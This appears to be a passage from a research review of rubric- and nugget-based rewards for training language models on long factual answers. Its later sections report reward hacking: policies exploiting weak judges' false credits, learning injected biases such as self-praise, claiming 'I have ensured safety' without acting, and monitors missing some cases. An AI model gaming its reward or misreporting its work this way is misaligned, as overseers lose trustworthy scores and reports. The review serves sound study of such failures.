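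Jahan and colleagues provide similar evidence from long answers, most of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They scored each answer on nine qualities and fitted a simple statistical model to predict which of two answers people had preferred. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, but factuality had only 0.05. The model was right 68% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. The individual weights may be unreliable, because relevance had a weight of −0.31 and people are unlikely to prefer irrelevant answers. Overlap between the qualities may have distorted the weights, and factuality would look unimportant if the automatic measure of it was poor. Even so, these results provide no evidence that people's votes are a good test of factual accuracy.

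Experts do somewhat better. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields to choose between answers and explain their choices. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an early search-using model from OpenAI. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive for the experts 12 times and for the crowdworkers 6 times. One expert rejected an answer for falsely stating that blood thinners break down clots, which a reader who didn't know better might have counted as a useful fact. The two groups had judged answers to different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

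The opposing view is that preferences capture qualities that the nugget list leaves out. Experts and crowdworkers in this study cited ease of understanding as the decisive reason for their preference equally often, and more often than any other reason. Xu and colleagues point out that such answers are meant to explain something to a non-expert, so this is not a superficial concern. An answer that the asker cannot follow has not informed them, even if its nugget recall is high. In the potatoes battle, only the user knew what the question meant, so it would be odd to call that vote a mistake.

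The information in an answer also affects votes. Miroyan and colleagues compared the same Gemini model with and without web search, hiding the citations so they couldn't sway voters. Over all 544 battles the two versions did about equally well, but on factual questions voters significantly preferred the version with search. Its answers typically had more precise dates, names and figures.

The asker is the best judge of which facts are important to them, which are new and whether the explanation is clear. An expert with access to the sources is a much better judge of correctness and is more likely to notice that something is missing. On a question about baldness, for instance, the expert preferred the answer with more causes and noted that neither answer mentioned genetics. A single vote combines all of these judgements, so low agreement between nugget scores and votes doesn't show which part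 of informativeness the nugget list missed.

Xu and colleagues recommend separate ratings for qualities such as factuality, completeness and ease of understanding. Their experts often disagreed about which answer was better overall because they gave these qualities different weight. Separate ratings would show, for example, whether nugget recall matches experts' ratings of completeness even when it doesn't predict which answer they prefer overall. Measuring novelty requires a different test, in which people answer questions on the topic before and after reading, and an expert checks what they have learned. Either method would take far longer than collecting votes, since the experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question just to compare two answers and explain their choice.

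## Training a model on the score

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than experts could supply. A single update to the policy can require scores for 512 answers, and a training run has many updates. A model judge with a list of criteria can score that many answers, and several groups have trained models this way.

### The reward loop and its costs

Before training starts, the developer collects questions and prepares a list of facts or other criteria for each one. The policy then writes several answers to a question, the judge labels each answer against the list, and a program combines the labels into a weighted score. The training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy, which then answers the next batch of questions. The developer can reuse the lists, but the judge has to label every new answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*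 (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares 19 methods of this general kind, nine of which use GRPO or an extension of it.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each part of the loop took for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Preparing lists for about 13,000 questions and training the judging models took around 20 hours on four H100 GPUs. Each training step used 16 H100s and covered 64 questions, with eight answers to each.

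| Part of one training step | With prepared lists | With a search for every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Scoring the answers | 127 seconds | 1,056 seconds |
| Updating the policy and other work | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |

Scoring takes 60% of training time even with prepared lists of facts, and 93% if the judge has to look up evidence for every claim, as in FActScore. Li, Wang and colleagues made their lists quickly by taking the facts from the model's own answers. The exhaustive search that Ma and colleagues use takes one to two hours per question.

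The developer also has to decide how many criteria the judge checks in each call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a separate call for each criterion, so that the verdict on one is less likely to influence the others. With 16 answers and 20 nuggets per question, this would take 320 calls. A cheaper judge can offset some of the cost. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges on three research systems, Gemini 3 Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the systems in the same order, although it gave all three higher scores.

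### Rubrics written from reference answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each question, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, usually close to 7. The model labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours to treat severe metabolic acidosis, in which the blood is too acidic. The essential items require an answer to use the right formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents. An important item requires it to explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

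Gunjal and colleagues combined the items in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each item separately and a program computes the weighted share that the answer satisfies. Essential items weigh 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, but a person can no longer see how the verdicts on individual items add up to the score.

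The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 grade without a rubric, implicit aggregation raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, both in relative terms. HealthBench grades medical answers against rubrics written by physicians, so it resembles the training reward. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the policy learned something beyond satisfying rubrics.

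A smaller experiment, with training and test questions both from HealthBench, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grade without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grade based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

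Showing the judge a reference answer gave nearly as large a gain as showing it a rubric written without a reference answer. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points, and the resulting rubrics worked about as well as those written by people.

The importance labels and pitfalls contributed little. Gunjal and colleagues measured a score of 37.2% with all items and labels. Starting from that full set, removing the labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, and keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. They suspect that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes may be too vague to penalise them. If so, adding a few model-written pitfalls to a nugget list would do little to prevent false statements.

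### Checklists compared with learned reward models

Developers more often train with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to give each answer a single score. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared two such models with checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To write the checklists, they had models of several sizes answer each request, then had Qwen2.5-72B list the ways an answer could fail.

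The same 72-billion-parameter model scored how well an answer met each item on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored each item 25 times, and the program averaged the scores. Where code could check an item, such as whether the answer contained a given word, the code's result also counted.

Viswanathan and colleagues had the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write two answers per request before training, instead of running the full loop. They used the scores to pick the better answer in each pair, then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Grading took about 92 hours on eight H100s, and training took about three. Cutting the number of scores per item to five reduced grading to 40 hours, with similar results on two of the three benchmarks they checked.

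| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Same judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

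The checklist was the only reward that lowered none of these scores, though it left IFEval almost unchanged. The first three benchmarks test whether an answer follows explicit instructions, which is close to what the checklist rewards. The other two compare whole answers, and Skywork gave better results on both. The paper's title therefore fairly describes the results on detailed instructions but not those on general quality. The comparison with the same judge without a checklist is stronger evidence for the checklist itself, since the checklist gave better results on all five benchmarks.

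The reward models were much better than the checklist at picking the answer people preferred. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of this ability, Skywork was right 98.1% of the time and the checklist 88.5%. Training on Skywork's choices still made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench, so a judge's accuracy on a preference test is a poor guide to how useful it will be as a reward.

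These checklists describe the requirements of a request, and the medical rubrics come from reference answers. Ma and colleagues propose lists of facts mined from sources, which they expect to resist reward hacking. They had not yet trained a policy with their judge, Search-Gen-V, so their results cover only its accuracy. They expect a more accurate reward to give better training, which seems reasonable, but the RewardBench comparison shows that it doesn't always do so.

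### Rewarding precision without a list

A reward can also work from the claims that an answer makes, without a list of facts that it should contain. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in this way. A larger model split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The reward was

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

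where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of all claims. *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and preference.

The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

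| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

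Rewarding precision did not make the answers less detailed here. The formula may have helped, since the 1 in the denominator limits an answer with one true claim to a reward of 1/2, while an answer with ten can reach 10/11. But GPT-4o judged the answers to be worse, and worst when the reward also included detail. Chen and colleagues found that the policy was adding correct statements barely related to the question. The preference term reduced this. A list of required facts would also show which facts an answer is missing, which a judge's overall preference does not.

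The original software took two minutes to check the claims in an answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running many checks at once. They used 32 H100s for checking alone, as many as they used for updating the policy.

### Five rewards for the same models

*From Refuse to Richness*, by Wang and colleagues, directly tests what happens when a list of key points is part of the reward. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and changed only the reward between runs. The training set had 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document to answer from. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of required and optional points, and GPT-OSS-120B merged the two lists into one of at most 25 points.

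In a single call, the judge labels each sentence of an answer as supported or not and each point as covered or missing. Grounding, *G*, is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. Coverage, *C*, is the required-first score, where the required points make up the first 0.8. *F* is the number of supported sentences, and *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

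| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding, detail and preference | G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1R |
| Coverage only | C |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.5G + 0.5C |
| Soft mixture | 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R |

The second reward adapts Chen and colleagues' formula, replacing precision with all-or-nothing grounding. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on four sets of factual questions. The grounding figure is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences.

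| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims per answer | DeepSeek: grounding | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Grounding, detail and preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |
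| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Soft mixture | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Each reward based on one measure alone improved that measure and worsened the other. The coverage figures include answers that failed the grounding test, so an answer gets credit for covering a point even if it also contains false statements. Without that credit, coverage could not be 0.546, because fewer than a tenth of the answers were fully grounded.

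### Why the rewards have these effects

Suppose an answer is fully grounded and covers some of ten required points. Another sentence would cover one more point, but there is a 20% chance that the judge will find that sentence unsupported.

When grounding is the only reward, including the sentence can't raise the reward and lowers it by 0.2 on average, so training favours leaving it out. The safest answer makes as few claims as possible. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

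With coverage as the only reward, the sentence adds 0.08 and carries no penalty. A sentence that covers no point isn't penalized either, so the policy can try every fact that might be on the list. This explains how claims per answer more than doubled on Qwen while grounding fell sharply.

The detail term has little effect. Going from 10 to 11 supported sentences adds less than 0.01 to the reward, while one unsupported sentence lowers it by 1. Adding a sentence for its detail therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of being unsupported is below about 1%. The term also counts any supported sentence, whether or not it is needed to answer the question.

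In the soft mixture, covering the new point adds 0.032 to the reward and losing grounding lowers it by 0.5, so adding the sentence raises the expected reward if its chance of error is below about 6%, which is still a cautious threshold. But if the answer already contains an unsupported sentence, another error doesn't lower the grounding term any further, and covering another point still raises the reward. If all eight answers to a question contain an error, the grounding term is the same for all of them, so the policy learns only from coverage and preference. With grounding as the only reward, it would learn nothing from that question.

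Length affects the grounding figures because a longer answer has more chances to include an unsupported sentence. If claims were independent and equally reliable, Qwen's original figures would imply that about 91% of its claims were supported. At that rate, about 32% of answers with 11.7 claims would be fully grounded, compared with 3% of answers with 36 claims. More than half of the improvement from the grounding-only reward could therefore come from shorter answers. Of the coverage-only answers, 9.7% were fully grounded, more than their length would predict. These estimates are rough because they use averages over different kinds of questions, but Wang and colleagues also report that claim support changed much less during training than whole-answer grounding did.

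### Results on separate benchmarks

Qwen's coverage collapsed on one of the four benchmarks whichever reward it was trained with, even the one that rewarded only coverage. That benchmark asks for biographies of people without supplying any text about them, so it is a closed-book test of what the model remembers. Because the four-benchmark average hides the drop, the table separates this benchmark from the other three. The table's scores are averages over the two evaluation judges.

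| Reward | Closed-book coverage | Coverage on the other three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Grounding only | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Grounding, detail and preference | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Coverage only | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Soft mixture | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The closed-book biographies account for about 70% of the fall in Qwen's average coverage under the grounding-only reward. Coverage fell less on the other benchmarks, and the gain from the soft mixture there was much larger than in the overall figures.

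Wang and colleagues attribute the poor closed-book results to the models' limited knowledge. This could explain low scores, but not why Qwen did so much better before training. The larger DeepSeek model had a closed-book coverage of only 0.05 before training, so Qwen's 0.39 may be the unusual result. The untrained Qwen model could have been tested differently, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

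The trade-off is clearer on FACTS Grounding, whose questions come with a document. With the grounding-only reward, Qwen's grounding rose from 0.44 to 0.81, but it made half as many claims and its coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43. With the soft mixture, its grounding rose to 0.58 and its coverage to 0.75. DeepSeek also improved on both measures with the equal mix of grounding and coverage. Its grounding rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and its coverage from 0.62 to 0.73, with slightly fewer claims. The two goals conflict less when the supplied document contains the required facts, because a model can cover them without guessing.

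An answer written without a document can be judged grounded because it contains very few claims. After training with the grounding, detail and preference reward, DeepSeek wrote closed-book biographies that averaged fewer than three claims, as counted by GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS judged 41% of the biographies fully grounded, but they covered only 0.5% of what the lists called for.

### Tests on other kinds of task

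Wang and colleagues also tested the models on tasks unlike the factual questions. CL-bench uses checklists to score how well a model applies information in a supplied text. For the creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

| Reward | Qwen: CL-bench | Qwen: creative writing | DeepSeek: CL-bench | DeepSeek: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
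| Before training | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding, detail and preference | 0.131 | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Coverage only | 0.159 | 0.376 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.135 | 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Soft mixture | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

Training only for grounding lowered both transfer scores on both models, perhaps because a model that learns to say little also does worse on stories and detailed tasks. Training only for coverage helped most on Qwen. The soft mixture was the only reward that improved average grounding and both transfer scores on both models, which is Wang and colleagues' main argument for it. On the factual questions alone, DeepSeek did better with the equal mix, which gave much higher grounding than the soft mixture and nearly the same coverage.

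The transfer scores provide little evidence about whether answers became more informative, because CL-bench rewards completing a checklist, as the training did, and factual support hardly matters in a story. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a reward that multiplies grounding by coverage, so that one unsupported sentence cancels all credit, transfers badly. The reasoning is the same as for the grounding-only result, but they report no scores for such a reward.

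Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may know more of the required facts and need to guess less. Language models wrote the lists, supplied the rewards and graded the results, and no people rated the answers. The judging prompt was largely the same in training and in the final factual tests. Since changing the judge can reverse a comparison, small differences between the rewards deserve little weight.

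### Lists of facts the model already knows

Some of the conflict between coverage and grounding comes from asking the policy for facts it does not know. Li, Wang and colleagues avoid this by building the nugget list from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. Another model extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and the program keeps the important, supported ones. This leaves about 11 facts per question.

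During training, the judge labels each listed fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing. Two scores follow:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision on the list = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

The second score penalises getting a listed fact wrong, but false statements about anything else don't affect it. To cover those, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a model to estimate, without running a search, how likely each claim is to be true. The truthfulness score is the average of these estimates over all the claims in an answer. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the model was right 83% of the time. The full reward also includes a small preference term and penalties for bad formatting and for answers longer than 850 tokens.

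The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Precision and the number of supported facts come from LongWiki, which tests long answers on Wikipedia topics. The count is divided by 32 and capped at 1. The win rate comes from another benchmark, LongFact, where GPT-4.1 compared the answers with the untrained model's.

| Weight on the fact list | Weight on truthfulness | Precision | Supported facts, as a share of 32 | Win rate |
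|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |

The trade-off appears again, but the fact list harmed precision much less here than coverage harmed grounding in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The model can already state the facts on the list, so it can cover them with less guessing. The measures also differ in that one extra false claim lowers precision slightly but reduces whole-answer grounding from 1 to 0. With equal weights on the list and truthfulness, precision rose well above its starting point and the number of supported facts rose slightly.

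The measure of supported facts counts any true claim, including trivial ones, so it doesn't show whether the answers covered the most important facts. The list also provides no reward for a fact that was absent from all eight of the model's original answers. Li, Wang and colleagues accept this because they want the model to express knowledge it already has, and they suggest adding retrieved or human-written facts when a task needs more. A search system needs these additions because its purpose is to find facts beyond the model's existing knowledge.

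## How training raises the score without improving the answers

A policy's score can rise during training because its answers have improved or because the judge gives more undeserved credit. It can also rise while the answers get worse in ways the list of criteria doesn't cover. The training experiments above mostly relied on language models for both the lists and the scores, so a higher score alone could not show which of these had happened. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the judge's mistakes from the list's omissions.

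Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question came with a rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of criteria written by language models. Each subject had two runs with the same training settings, one with GPT-4o mini as the judge and the other with GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models that took no part in the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel.

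Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o mini, the weak judge, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its mistakes were false credits, which made up a fifth of all its verdicts in science. GPT-4o mini is much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers still use weak judges.

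If the training judge decides that an answer meets a criterion and the panel disagrees, the problem is likely the judge. If the panel prefers the trained model when grading with the rubric but the original model when grading without it, the problem is likely the rubric.

### New credits that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the policy's answers to 300 test questions. They looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel members reject:

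exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge credits four triangle-trade nuggets at step 50 that it did not credit at step 25. Three are vital (weight 1 each) and one is okay (weight 0.5). If the whole panel rejects the okay nugget and one of the vital ones, the exploitation rate is 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.43. If only two panel members reject another vital nugget, the rate stays the same.

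| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the late progress in both subjects was therefore false. The 39% rate at the first checkpoint is less surprising given that the untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. At that level, even a judge that wrongly gives credit in 10% of its verdicts would be wrong about roughly a third of the credits it gives.

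Some of the later rise in the exploitation rate could come from the judge's random mistakes, which make up a larger share of any new credit once a policy stops improving. But random mistakes would not keep raising the total score. The weak judge's score rose until the end of training or close to it, while the panel's score in medicine levelled off at about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

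The weak judge harmed the policy mostly by preventing further improvement. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score at step 450 was 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat the exploitation rate as a lower bound because a credit counts as false only if the whole panel rejects it. The rate is a lower bound only if those unanimous rejections are correct. They tested the panel against about 3,000 verdicts by human experts in each subject, using answers from older GPT-4 models. Unanimous rejection predicted the experts' verdicts with an F1 of about 0.80, averaged over passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well on its own, and GPT-4o mini reached about 0.75. So when the panel and the strong judge disagree, it is unclear which is right, and some of the strong judge's 15%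 to 21% exploitation rate may come from the panel's mistakes.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related measure, the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits but a stronger judge rejects. It includes old credits as well as new ones, so it measures how inflated the current score is, while the exploitation rate measures how much of the latest progress is false.

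### The mistakes that judges make

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then described the mistake in one sentence without mentioning the subject. A smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The table illustrates the groups by pairing nuggets about the triangle trade with invented answers.

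| Mistake | Share | Nugget | What the answer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound fact | 36.0% | African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | African rulers sold slaves to Europeans |
| Inferring something unstated | 34.6% | African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | European ships brought firearms to ports where African rulers sold captives |
| Accepting a related fact or topic | 29.4% | African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Wars were common in West Africa at the time |

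In about a third of cases, the criterion combined two requirements and the answer met only one. The judging prompt already required an answer to meet every part to get credit, so a clearer instruction may not be enough. AutoNuggetizer's lists also contain such compound nuggets.

GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have written more text of the kinds that both judges tend to misread, rather than discovering a single trick. This may be because a vague sentence on the right topic takes less knowledge to write than an exact one.

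### Giving a judge a known bias

A real judge has many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they add the bias themselves:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, kind wishes, praise of the answer itself and a fixed layout. Each of the eight runs trained Qwen3-4B with one feature, on either medical questions or instruction-following tasks.

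In six of the runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table gives the training step at which this began, which is when the gap between the two scores and the use of the feature in top-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Medical questions | Instruction-following tasks |
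|---|---|---|
| Kind wishes | 68 | did not happen |
| Particular words | 91 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | did not happen | 301 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 478 |

The policy exploited a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps on medical questions, answers with kind wishes had about the same odds of a good rubric score as other answers. Answers that praised themselves had little more than half those odds, and the policy took almost seven times as long to exploit that bias as the one for kind wishes. There were only six runs, but the policy exploited the biases in the expected order in both sets of tasks.

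CHERRL did not test a bias toward long answers. If the pattern holds, a policy should find that bias early, because longer answers also tend to contain more nuggets.

Once the policy had found a bias, its use of the feature usually spread quickly. The fixed layout was the exception, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When Wang, Hao and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

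Self-praise did the most harm. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The other two biases on medical questions left it at 43.2 and 44.4, erasing most of the gain. Shan and Shao describe a similar failure in which a policy writes "I have ensured safety" without having done anything to ensure it. A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most natural biases, and the main experiments used only one small model.

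Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the problem from training logs without being told about the bonus. A monitor that read three answers at each of 16 checkpoints, one checkpoint at a time, missed three of the six cases. Giving it the reward scores did not help. An agent that could compare early and late answers found all six. A shortcut such as a friendly closing line is suspicious only when nearly every answer has it.

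### A warning sign from the policy itself

Having three frontier models check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same answers with and without the rubric:

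gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, a gap of −0.4. If later training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same answers with or without the rubric.

The idea depends on the policy being able to follow a rubric it can read. The untrained model could do this well. On medical questions, the panel scored its answers 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without. Training should close this gap by teaching the policy to write the better answers without seeing the rubric. If the policy is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead, the gap should stop closing.

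With the weak judge, the gap was smallest partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and then stopped shrinking or widened. The weak judge's own score did not indicate that the panel's score had peaked. Within each run, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both improve early in training would correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peak is better evidence.

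A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, although the benefit was small here. For the three sizes of policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge, stopping at the judge's highest score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points out of 100 on the panel's score. Stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points.

The gap also cannot reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how close the policy is to answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, and those runs were a success by the panel's rubric scores.

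### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then used 500 questions to compare the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On 432 questions, a majority of the panel chose a winner both times. On 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

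The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The overall rating fell with both judges, but with the weak judge it fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science. Even in science, the policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

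The prompt for judging without the rubric probably contributed to these results. It tells the judge to rate conciseness and relevance separately, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. A looser prompt might produce more lenient ratings. No physicians or patients compared the answers, so the three models could also share a bias against long answers that human readers don't have. The effect was weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24.

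Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once per setting, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Two later projects independently found the same pattern. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical questions with a different judge. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. The average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, probably close to the most the 2,000-token limit allowed.

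One of their examples is an answer about whether allergies can cause coughing. The policy covers the causes and the usual medicines, signs off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then starts again. It signs off twice more, each time returning to the same antihistamines under a new heading, and the text breaks off in the middle of a list.

In a physics example, the policy correctly calculates the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then adds a verification step that wrongly describes the force as conservative, which would make the work zero. The policy keeps its original answer, but a student reading the solution would find two incompatible explanations.

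*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because it covers three training runs per setting and uses criteria that physicians wrote. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its coverage of HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. For the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria from this set that applied, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. The grader was a language model, but it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

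The reversal occurs on only some kinds of task. When two judges compared the models without a rubric, both preferred the original model in medicine but the trained one in dialogue and, almost every time, in writing. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 90% of the comparisons it decided and the other in 1%. Whether training seems to have made the answers worse can therefore depend on the judge, even without a rubric.

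### What the rubrics pay for

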